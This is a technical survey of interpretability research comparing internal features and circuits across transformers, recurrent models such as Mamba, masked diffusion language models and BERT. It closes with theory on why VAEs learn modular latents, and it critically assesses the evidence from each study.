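Wang and colleagues compared individual features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They needed units that exist in both networks, so they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each autoencoder turns the 768-dimensional residual stream vector into 24,576 non-negative feature activations, then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of 24,576 learned directions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, so only a few features are active on any one token.

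They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature p, they computed the Pearson correlation with every Mamba feature m,

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²),

where i runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average. They kept only the highest value.

To illustrate what the score measures, suppose the text is "The dog chased the puppy past the old horse.", which has ten tokens including the full stop. The table gives made-up activations for one Pythia feature and four Mamba features on three of these tokens. All five features have zero activation on the other seven.

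| Feature | dog | puppy | horse | Correlation with the Pythia feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mamba A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mamba B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Mamba C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Mamba D | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.16 |

Feature A scores 1 because correlation ignores scale. Feature B responds to the same words as the Pythia feature but more strongly to "puppy", while C responds to "horse" instead of "puppy". Both score 0.76, so a score in this range is not enough to tell whether two features have the same meaning. The Pythia feature's final score would be 1, its score with A.

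In the real models, the best match in Mamba for each Pythia feature averaged 0.74. Wang and colleagues compared this with two baselines. A second set of autoencoders, trained on the same Pythia model, averaged 0.81, and a second Pythia model, trained from another random seed, averaged 0.76. Retraining the autoencoders therefore lowers the average by 0.19 from a perfect 1, retraining Pythia as well lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. For over 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. RWKV, another recurrent model, gave similar but slightly lower scores.

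The loss from retraining is a known weakness of sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features. The type of autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used was more stable across seeds than newer types. Even so, when a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba, Mamba's autoencoder may have missed it.

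Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's MLP neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found correlations close to zero. The two networks could still share features, since each may spread the same feature over its neurons differently.

Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. This pattern was weaker near the input, where Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two.

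### Simple features and the search for a maximum

The highest scores mostly belong to features that respond to a single token, such as an opening parenthesis. Both models use the same tokenizer and start from a vector that identifies the current token, so any network that retains this information can have a feature for "(" that matches almost perfectly. Such a match gives little information about how the networks process the text. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, and most of these probably respond to a single token.

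More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both networks responded to the same theme but more strongly to different examples, as with feature B in the table. Most features that scored below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues try to remove the effect of complexity by subtracting each feature's score with the second Pythia from its score with Mamba. The small average difference is therefore better evidence of similarity than the 0.74.

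Taking the maximum over many candidates also raises the scores. Each Pythia feature had 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 candidates in Mamba. Features for dogs, pets and vets are active in the same passages, so a Pythia feature with no true counterpart will still correlate with a related feature in Mamba, and more candidates make a strong correlation more likely. Chance alone adds very little over a million tokens. If the candidates were random and often active, their correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the largest would be about 0.005. The second Pythia has half as many layers as Mamba and so offered half as many candidates. The true effect of changing the architecture may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.02.

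A feature's best-match score is especially hard to interpret without a baseline. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98 per cent of the features in a middle layer of Mamba-130M align with a feature of Pythia-70M. They used the Jaccard index to compare the sets of tokens on which two features are active. Each of the 12,288 Mamba features had a best score between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing this range. Two features that are active equally often and have an index of 0.41 share only 58 per cent of their tokens. Two unrelated features would reach 0.35 by chance if each were active on slightly more than half of all tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues leave measuring the chance level to future work, and until it is measured, the 99.98 per cent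 is not evidence that the features match.

### Neurons that recur across models

Another approach accepts a pair of units only if each is the other's best match, which prevents many units from being matched to the same one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to MLP neurons in transformers. It calls the matched units Rosetta neurons, after *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which found units for the same concepts in vision models with different tasks and architectures.

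Dravid and colleagues compared language models from four families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model and matched its neurons with those of each of several other models that processed the same images. These other models had learned by pairing images with captions, by self-distillation (imitating another version of the same network) or by restoring hidden parts of images. They found shared neurons in every combination, which is evidence that some features persist when the training objective changes.

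In both language and vision, the number of shared neurons grew as roughly the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the total number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60 per cent. The matching procedure alone doesn't produce this growth. Untrained networks gave few matches and no consistent trend with size, and the trend also disappeared when the researchers mismatched the two models' inputs.

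The shared neurons were also more selective than the rest. Dravid and colleagues used one of them, from Pythia-6.9B, to pick out the JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 out of a possible 1, while a neuron that responds to JavaScript but has no match in the other model scored 0.09. Because shared neurons are unusually easy to interpret, studying only them will overstate how interpretable and how alike the networks are as a whole.

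### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, which makes it unnecessary to pair up features afterwards. Each feature has one activation, computed from both models' internal vectors, and two directions, d_A and d_B, which help to rebuild model A's vector and model B's. The ratio

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

compares the lengths of the directions. It is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and 1 for a feature exclusive to model A.

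Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders on two model pairs, Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. All four models are transformers, so their architectures differ much less than those of Pythia and Mamba.

Researchers tested whether the features shared by Llama and Qwen have the same effect in both models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding Qwen directions into a new vector. Adding this vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the matched directions influence behaviour.

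Crosscoders are biased towards finding shared features, since a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on artificial data with known concepts and found that the concepts exclusive to one model appeared later in training than the shared ones. They therefore designed a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model. It found more of the exclusive concepts but also mislabelled more shared ones as exclusive.

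On the real models, this version found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying either feature changed its own model's answers but hardly affected the other model's. The Llama feature appeared in only four of five training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a concept is not necessarily exclusive to a model just because the feature is. Llama may well represent the party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

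The bias towards sharing makes other results harder to interpret too. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on several vision models and found many concepts that were active across architectures and training objectives, although one model, DINOv2, also had unique features. Some of the shared concepts did not appear when each model had its own autoencoder. They may be real features that separate training missed, or joint training may have created them.

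*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. It counted 18,940 features as shared, but that count depends heavily on the cut-off because the features did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups.

### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Interpretability tools may transfer to a new architecture even if particular circuits do not. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV:

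- A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show a behaviour and on answers that do not. Adding it to the residual stream should make the behaviour more likely. In Mamba-2.8B, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. In both models, several behaviours, including sycophancy, barely responded.
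- The tuned lens is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that converts the residual stream into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.
- A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. Probes trained only on easy Alice prompts could still identify the correct answers to hard Bob prompts well above chance.

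These tools need only a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have, so the tools' success does not show that the models compute anything in the same way. Later work on steering has a similar limit. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by a constant and raised the benchmark scores of seven models by an average of 8.27 per cent. In Mamba-130M, however, they selected 668 of 768 candidates, too many to locate a specific mechanism.

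A recurrent model also keeps information in its state, where tools built for the residual stream can miss it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied the Jacobian lens to both the residual stream and the state. This method uses derivatives to estimate which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce later. In one prompt, they asked Mamba-2 about the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border".

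The state lens recovered such intermediate concepts from Mamba-2 better than the residual lens did on all six kinds of task. On typo correction it scored 0.71 against 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. But recovering a concept did not give reliable control over how the model used it. When Wang and Reid swapped one intermediate concept for another, both Pythia and the recurrent models gave the answer that followed from the new concept in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials.

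These results show that Wang and colleagues' comparison is incomplete because it used only the residual stream. A transformer computes its stored keys and values from the residual stream one position at a time, so residual-stream features cover much of the information it stores. Mamba's state combines information from many positions and may contain features that don't appear in any single residual vector.

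Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built a sparse autoencoder for the recurrent state. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, each token adds a matrix to the state, and Young's autoencoder learns a dictionary of matrices of the same form. In 92.4 per cent of cases, replacing the model's own matrix with a learned one disturbed the output less than deleting it did. In a Mamba-2 model, the figure was 88.1 per cent. However, retraining the autoencoder from another seed reproduced fewer than 1 per cent of the learned matrices, so a poor match between two architectures would not show that the architectures differ.

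### The same feature from different circuits

Even a perfect match between two networks' features does not show that the networks compute them in the same way. For example, both a recurrent network and a transformer might have a feature that is active whenever the current token is inside brackets. The recurrent network could keep a running total in its state, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing bracket, with the feature active whenever the total is above zero. In the text "f ( a ( b ) c ) d", the total is 2 at "b", 1 at "c" and 0 at "d". The transformer could instead have an attention head that averages over all the brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1. This average is above zero at the same tokens as the running total.

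If both features switch between 0 and 1, their correlation is 1 on any text with properly paired brackets. An intervention at "b" would distinguish the networks. Setting the recurrent network's total to zero there makes every later total wrong, so its feature is off at "c". Setting the attention head's output to zero at "b" leaves its feature at "c" unchanged, because the head attends to the brackets again at "c".

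Mamba's induction circuit differs mildly from a transformer's, using a short convolution in place of the previous-token head. GPT-2 and Pythia may differ more from each other. Dravid and colleagues found neurons that recur in both families and in OPT, but Sun and Toneva's results suggest that the two families use different algorithms for indirect object identification. These findings are compatible because networks can share some features and still combine them differently.

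## Changing the training objective while keeping the transformer

Most of the models compared so far were trained to predict the next token, so their shared objective could explain why their circuits look alike. Masked diffusion language models help test this because they keep the transformer but train it to restore masked tokens. They generate text by unmasking it over several passes.

### Small models that differ in little else

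In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small transformers with one, two or three layers. At each depth, some models learned next-token prediction and others learned masked diffusion. All the models had 16 attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks, and they were trained on the same text with the same batch size and number of steps. Apart from the objective, models of the same depth differed only in the attention mask, which controls the positions each head can read. Heads could read in both directions in the diffusion models but only backwards in the next-token models.

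The test text was a run of 256 random tokens followed by the same run again. In the forward test, the researchers masked some tokens in the second copy, and the diffusion model had to recover them from the first. In the reverse test, they masked tokens in the first copy instead. The next-token model predicted the same tokens of the second copy from the text to their left, so it had no reverse test. The induction score is

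S = average of [log p(correct token, repeated text) − log p(correct token, unrepeated text)],

measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats forward and 4.07 in reverse, which means that repetition made the correct token about 60 times as likely in either direction. Models with only one layer scored close to zero under both objectives. In the deeper models the ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps, and somewhat earlier under diffusion.

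The two-layer next-token model scored 3.46. To find out why the diffusion model did better, Catruna and Radoi varied which of the four tokens on either side of the masked one were visible. With only the left four visible, the diffusion model scored 2.23. With all eight visible, it scored 4.39, close to the sum of its scores with either side alone. Its advantage therefore comes from using both sides, and it is worse than the next-token model at induction from the left alone.

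That weakness may come partly from training on fewer predictions. The models are trained for the same number of steps, but a diffusion model learns only from the masked tokens, which under this masking schedule are a little over a third of the text on average, while a next-token model learns from every position.

### The bidirectional induction circuit

Suppose that the tokens X A Y appear in one copy and that A is masked in the other. The diffusion model recovers A in three steps:

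1. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes the identity of the left neighbour into each position, and a next-token head writes the identity of the right neighbour. If m is the vector for the mask symbol, and P and N are what the two heads write, the masked position now holds m + P(x) + N(y). The position of the visible A holds a + P(x) + N(y).
2. In the second layer, some induction heads compare the P parts of the two positions, and others compare the N parts. A match on either side directs attention from the masked position to the visible A.
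3. The induction heads' value and output matrices copy A's identity to the masked position.

Nothing in these steps depends on which copy comes first, so the same heads can copy from the past or the future.

In next-token models, the first step of the induction circuit has only the previous-token half, and the circuit also builds its query differently. The current token is visible, so it can supply the query. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Redwood Research found that the previous-token head contributes mainly to the induction head's keys. In a diffusion model, every masked position starts from the same vector m, which carries no information about the missing token, so the first-layer heads have to supply both the query and the key.

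Catruna and Radoi confirmed this from the weights. They split each induction head's attention score into contributions from pairs of earlier components. The largest came from the pair in which the same first-layer head supplied both the query and the key. It added 2.7 to 8.3 to the score before the softmax, and no other pair added more than 2.4. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, prevents a clean split, so they first converted the diffusion models into versions without it. The converted two-layer models scored slightly lower, at 3.67 nats on average.

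### Testing the two pathways

All six converted models, three with two layers and three with three layers, had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head and four or five induction heads in the second layer. In the two-layer models, disabling the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and disabling the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1 nats. These two drops can add up to more than the whole score because both heads feed the same copying step.

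Prompts with conflicting evidence show that either side can influence the answer by itself. The researchers asked for the token between X and Y, but the text contained X A Q and J B Y, so the left neighbour pointed to A and the right neighbour to B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability, with log probabilities differing by −0.01 to 0.32. When both neighbours pointed to A, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8. In the conflict case, disabling the previous-token head moved the prediction towards B, and disabling the next-token head moved it towards A.

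The circuit also uses slightly more context than the three steps include. The score was 2.28 nats when only one neighbour on each side matched and 4.29 when two did. Further matches added almost nothing. Some weaker first-layer heads read from two positions away, and disabling one of them lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. Next-token models do something similar, since the induction heads in Redwood's replication also matched on two preceding tokens.

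### Objective or attention mask

The second pathway requires two-way attention because a next-token head has to read from a later position. The query comes from a different source because the token is hidden at the position where the model has to predict it. The circuit thus seems to depend on what information is available at each position, but the algorithm is the same under both objectives, with the model tagging tokens with their neighbours, matching the tags and copying.

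The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention mask. Giving a next-token model two-way attention would not help, because the model could attend to the token it is meant to predict. A masked-prediction model restricted to earlier positions would be a useful control, but Catruna and Radoi did not train one. They also studied only random tokens and networks without MLP blocks, so larger diffusion models might handle natural text differently.

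The diffusion models also learned to estimate the share of masked tokens in a text, an ability more clearly connected to their objective. This share varies between texts during training and is not given explicitly in the input. Catruna and Radoi trained a linear probe to estimate it from the residual stream at a single position. The probe failed on the input vectors, but after the first layer it explained 82 to 91 per cent of the variation. The models also used this information. When they copied the masking-rate direction from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model's prediction became less certain, on average by about 40 per cent of the difference in certainty between the two texts. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

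Induction hardly depends on this signal. With the two nearest tokens on each side visible, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats, as the masking rate reached 90 per cent. Larger models also seem sensitive to the masking rate. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that activations in diffusion language models vary with it, and therefore trains sparse autoencoders on texts masked at many rates.

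### Converting a next-token model to diffusion

Training a large diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a finished next-token model and continue training it on masked diffusion. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two models made this way with their originals. Dream-7B comes from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B comes from LLaMA-2-7B. Each diffusion model has the same layout as its original and started from its weights, so their components can be compared one by one.

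Kong and colleagues used four tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to work out which of two people received something, and in Greater-Than, it has to continue a text with a year later than one already given. Both can be solved from the text to the left. In Countdown, the model has to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8. In semantic infilling, it has to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. The researchers classed these last two as global tasks because the answer is easier to predict from the text on both sides than from the left side alone.

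For each task, they chose 500 examples that both models in a pair answered correctly. They used the attribution method EAP-IG to estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer, and kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each model. Edge overlap is the Jaccard index of the two sets. If the models share s connections, it equals s / (2,000 − s), so a low index can still mean a substantial number of shared connections. The second measure is the centre of gravity,

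CoG = Σ l·Aₗ / Σ Aₗ,

where l is a layer's number and Aₗ is the total attribution of its components. It gives the average depth of the components that matter most. The table includes the number of shared connections that each overlap implies.

| Task | Model pair | Edge overlap | Shared connections | Centre before | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
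| Indirect object identification | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

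On Countdown, almost none of the strongest connections survived, and the centre moved from about layer 17 to layer 5. On indirect object identification, more survived and the centre moved slightly later. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training largely preserves the old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the task depends on the whole sequence.

### How much of the old circuit survives

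"Largely preserved" is a generous description of the result for indirect object identification, because most of the strongest connections changed. Dream kept about a third of Qwen's 1,000 strongest connections, and DiffuLLaMA kept about a sixth of LLaMA's. That is still far more than chance, since models of this size have hundreds of thousands of connections and two random sets of 1,000 would share only a handful.

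Removing the shared connections reduced accuracy on indirect object identification to 28 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen connections that the two models do not share left it at 92 per cent. The model therefore still relies on the old connections. The result is weaker evidence about whether the new ones matter, because randomly chosen connections may have had little influence to begin with. A fairer comparison would remove non-shared connections with attribution scores as high as those of the shared ones.

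Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanism changed, either. Altering the names in the comparison prompts in a different way doubled the overlap between Qwen and Dream on indirect object identification, from 0.193 to 0.390. Bayat Makou and colleagues found similar instability when they repeatedly extracted a copying circuit from a single model, even though the resulting circuits did the same job. Comparing two extractions from Qwen alone would show how much of the difference between Qwen and Dream comes from the method.

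Overlap also does not distinguish the two kinds of task. Between Qwen and Dream, it is higher for semantic infilling than for indirect object identification. Between LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA, it is only slightly higher for Greater-Than than for Countdown. The argument for task-dependent reorganisation therefore depends mainly on depth. The centre moved 9 to 12 layers earlier on Countdown and infilling in the main experiment, and 4 to 6 layers earlier on Greater-Than.

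The depth result is strongest for Countdown. It held in both pairs and with anywhere from 50 to 1,000 connections kept. The result for infilling is less certain because the size of the shift depends heavily on how many passes Dream takes to fill in the phrase. In the main experiment, which used three passes, the shift was about 10 layers. With two or four passes, it was only about 3 layers, which is smaller than the shift for Greater-Than.

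Disabling selected components in layers 2 to 8 reduced the diffusion model's accuracy on Countdown from 91 to 35 per cent, while control ablations left it at 89. The early layers are therefore necessary for the task. But the result doesn't show that diffusion training made them more important, because there is no matching test of the original next-token model. The ablation also replaced the components' outputs with zeros, which can exaggerate their importance.

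Countdown is also where diffusion training helped most. Accuracy rose from 24 per cent in Qwen to 48 per cent in Dream, and from 25 per cent in LLaMA to 32 per cent in DiffuLLaMA. Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both models solved, which excluded those Dream had newly learned to solve. Dream's circuit for those problems could differ even more from Qwen's.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. Kong and colleagues point out that conversion to diffusion also changed the training data, the optimisation and how the model produces its answers, and attribute the differences to the conversion as a whole. Continuing next-token training on the new data would show how much a circuit changes without a new objective.

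### Whether single components become less specialised

Kong and colleagues also examined the 100 components with the highest attribution in each model. To see which words each component favours, they multiplied its output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. On indirect object identification, influential heads in Qwen favoured names such as "Dan" and "Ben". Two of Dream's influential MLP blocks favoured "Browser" and "Kremlin".

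The researchers measured how strongly each component favoured names over the other words among its ten highest-scoring tokens. The median was 0.90 in Qwen and 0.89 in LLaMA, but only 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA. They conclude that diffusion models rely less on a few specialised components and spread the evidence across more components.

Results on the other tasks support this less clearly. The table shows the average gap between a component's highest and second-highest token scores. A larger gap means the component favours one token more strongly.

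| Task | Qwen | Dream | LLaMA | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 3.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Semantic infilling | 3.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Dream's components favour particular output words much less strongly than Qwen's, but LLaMA's components already favoured them only weakly before diffusion training. Qwen and LLaMA, both next-token models, differ far more on this measure than LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA do. Depth may also distort the comparison, because early components usually prepare information for later layers instead of favouring particular output words. Moving a computation earlier could therefore make its components look unspecialised. Indirect object identification avoids this problem because the centre of its computation did not move earlier, and on that task both diffusion models favoured names less strongly than their originals did. The method would still miss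 components that have a specialised role but don't favour particular words.

### Diffusion training from scratch

Starting weights can hide the effect of a new training objective. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes LLaDA-8B, which learned masked diffusion from scratch, alongside Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, a diffusion model initialised from Qwen's weights. In roughly the first 13 of LLaDA's 32 layers, the residual stream vectors before and after each layer have a cosine similarity above 0.95, so these layers barely change the stream's direction. Qwen has no such stretch of layers, and Dream's similarities across layers closely follow Qwen's despite its diffusion training.

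They then skipped the layers that changed the vector least, never two in a row. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94 per cent of its original performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen kept 82 per cent with two layers skipped and only 42 per cent with four. Dream's results fell between the two. Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's redundant early layers to the diffusion objective. This is plausible, but LLaDA was their only model of this kind, and it also differs from Qwen in training data and depth.

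Kong and colleagues found important computation in the early layers of converted diffusion models, which seems to conflict with the finding that LLaDA's early layers are redundant, but the two studies measure different things. A layer can make a small change to the residual stream that is essential for one task but would barely affect similarity averaged over many tokens. Dream's overall profile resembles Qwen's, yet its attribution on Countdown is concentrated much earlier, so a model can keep its general organisation while changing which layers it uses for a particular task. The models also differ, since LLaDA has no inherited weights. Applying Kong and colleagues' attribution method to LLaDA would show whether the early shift also occurs without them.

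### Attention sinks and retrieval heads

In next-token transformers, many heads give most of their attention to one token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token, whatever its content. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks in diffusion models too, but many of them move as the model unmasks the text. In the diffusion model LLaDA, sinks tend to form on punctuation, white space and end-of-text markers. In Dream, another diffusion model, they depend more on position and often move from right to left.

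The researchers then prevented heads from attending to the strongest sinks. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K. MMaDA is a text-and-image model built from LLaDA.

| Model | Intact | 1 sink blocked | 5 sinks blocked | 10 sinks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (next-token) | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dream-7B (converted to diffusion) | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
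| MMaDA-8B (diffusion) | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |

Blocking a single attention sink made Llama almost useless but barely affected the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how the models generate text. A diffusion model first unmasks the tokens it is most confident about, so if the intervention makes one position uncertain, the model can fill it in later, whereas a next-token model has to generate tokens in order. Measuring the error on a single pass would help separate the effects of the generation procedure from those of the internal mechanism.

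*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that attention in LLaDA and Dream is spread over shifting positions. The paper identified retrieval heads by scoring how often each head attends to the requested information while the model generates its answer. High-scoring heads appeared mostly in the middle and later layers. Retrieval heads therefore seem to exist in diffusion models as well, although the score only measures where heads attend, not the effect of removing them.

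Dai and colleagues link the shifting attention to better use of information in the prompt. Adding relevant passages to factual questions raised average scores by 26 points for LLaDA and 13 for Dream, compared with 7 for Llama and 10 for Qwen. Dream and Qwen are the closest match because Dream began as a Qwen model, and their gains differ only slightly. LLaDA gained much more, but it had the lowest score without the passages and so had more room to improve.

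### Features in diffusion models

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, and on the autoregressive models Qwen and LLaMA for comparison, and found interpretable features. It did not match individual features between the two kinds of model, so its results cannot show whether the training objective changes which features a model learns.

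The models did respond differently to the autoencoders. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes predictions worse, because the reconstruction loses information. In the early layers of both Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes made predictions better. This effect was absent or much weaker in the next-token models. Dream inherited its weights from Qwen but shares the effect with LLaDA, so diffusion training is a more likely cause than the inherited weights. It is not known why the predictions improve.

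In Dream, the features at a position also kept changing after the model had fixed the token there, especially in deep layers, because two-way attention lets newly unmasked tokens affect that position. Next-token models do not allow this, because later text cannot alter the vectors at earlier positions. A circuit extracted from a single pass therefore captures only part of how a diffusion model reaches its answer. However, Kong and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of the selected components were the same from one pass to the next, so the passes may repeat much of the same computation.

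Adding a feature's direction to the activations often changed the text more successfully in diffusion models than in autoregressive models. On a measure that combines the intended change with fluency, the best score in the deepest layer tested was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen. But *DLM-Scope* added the direction in each of 30 passes in the diffusion models, so the higher scores may reflect repeated intervention rather than more influential features.

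### Masked encoders such as BERT

Masked prediction is older than diffusion language models. BERT, an encoder from 2018, also predicts masked tokens from the text on both sides, but it was trained with a roughly constant masking rate and was not designed to write whole texts. Few studies compare its circuits with those of next-token models. The closest evidence concerns individual neurons that help models make a verb agree with its subject.

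Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found two mechanisms for agreement in next-token models, depending on the structure of the sentence. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the method to several versions of BERT and to XGLM, a multilingual next-token model. In "The doctor near the cars observes it", the verb should be singular. The researchers calculated the ratio

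y = p(observe) / p(observes),

which should be below 1. They then changed one neuron's activation to the value it has when the sentence begins with "The doctors", left the other neurons alone, and measured the relative change in y. A large increase means that the neuron helps the model to choose the right form.

BERT and XGLM have different training objectives, but these led to similar organisation at the level of layers and neurons. In both models, the layers with the strongest effects on agreement depended on whether the subject and verb were adjacent or separated by other words. Mueller and colleagues found the same two patterns across the languages they tested, including English, German and Finnish. The most influential agreement neurons in multilingual BERT and XGLM overlapped little or not at all with those that tracked common word pairs, so they were not simply responding to words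 that often occur together.

The neurons differed more. XGLM used many of the same agreement neurons for different languages, whereas multilingual BERT mostly did not. Agreement also depended on fewer neurons in the masked models. Kong and colleagues found the reverse when they converted next-token models to diffusion, with the influential components becoming less specialised. However, the studies used different tasks and measures. XGLM also has twice as many layers as multilingual BERT and about five times as many parameters, so model size as well as the objective could explain the difference between these two models.

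## Theory of when training produces modular or distributed structure

Comparisons between trained models seldom isolate the effect of the training objective, because the models also differ in size, data or starting weights. A mathematical test can isolate it by mixing a modular network's internal variables together and adjusting the later weights to undo the mixing. If the loss stays the same, the objective does not favour the modular version, and any modularity must have another cause.

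*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) gives the example of a VAE for faces whose latents are the angle of the head a, the brightness of the skin s and the length of the hair h. One could replace the first latent with 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h and the other two with similar mixtures. This rotation of the latent space loses no information, and a decoder that first rotates back produces the same faces, but no latent has a clear meaning any more.

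### The ELBO and the diagonal posterior

Rolínek and colleagues proved that rotating the latents leaves the ELBO unchanged. The reconstruction term doesn't change because the decoder undoes the rotation, and the KL term doesn't change because the standard normal prior is symmetric under rotation. The ELBO by itself therefore does not favour modular latents.

The preference comes from a restriction on the posterior, the distribution that the encoder produces. A standard VAE's encoder allows no correlations between latents, so the posterior's covariance matrix is diagonal. Rotating a diagonal posterior generally introduces correlations, which the encoder cannot represent. Rolínek and colleagues assume that engineers adopted the restriction mainly for convenience, hence the "accident" in their title.

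This matters because of how a VAE distributes noise. Sampling from the posterior adds noise to every latent, and the KL term limits the total precision of the latents. Reconstruction is best when most of the noise is in the latents that affect the output least. Suppose the decoder turns two latents x and y into three pixels with the values 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise with variances σₓ² and σᵧ² then adds an average squared error of

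50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²,

where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². If the KL term fixes σₓσᵧ at 1, the lowest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. Reaching it requires much less noise in x than in y.

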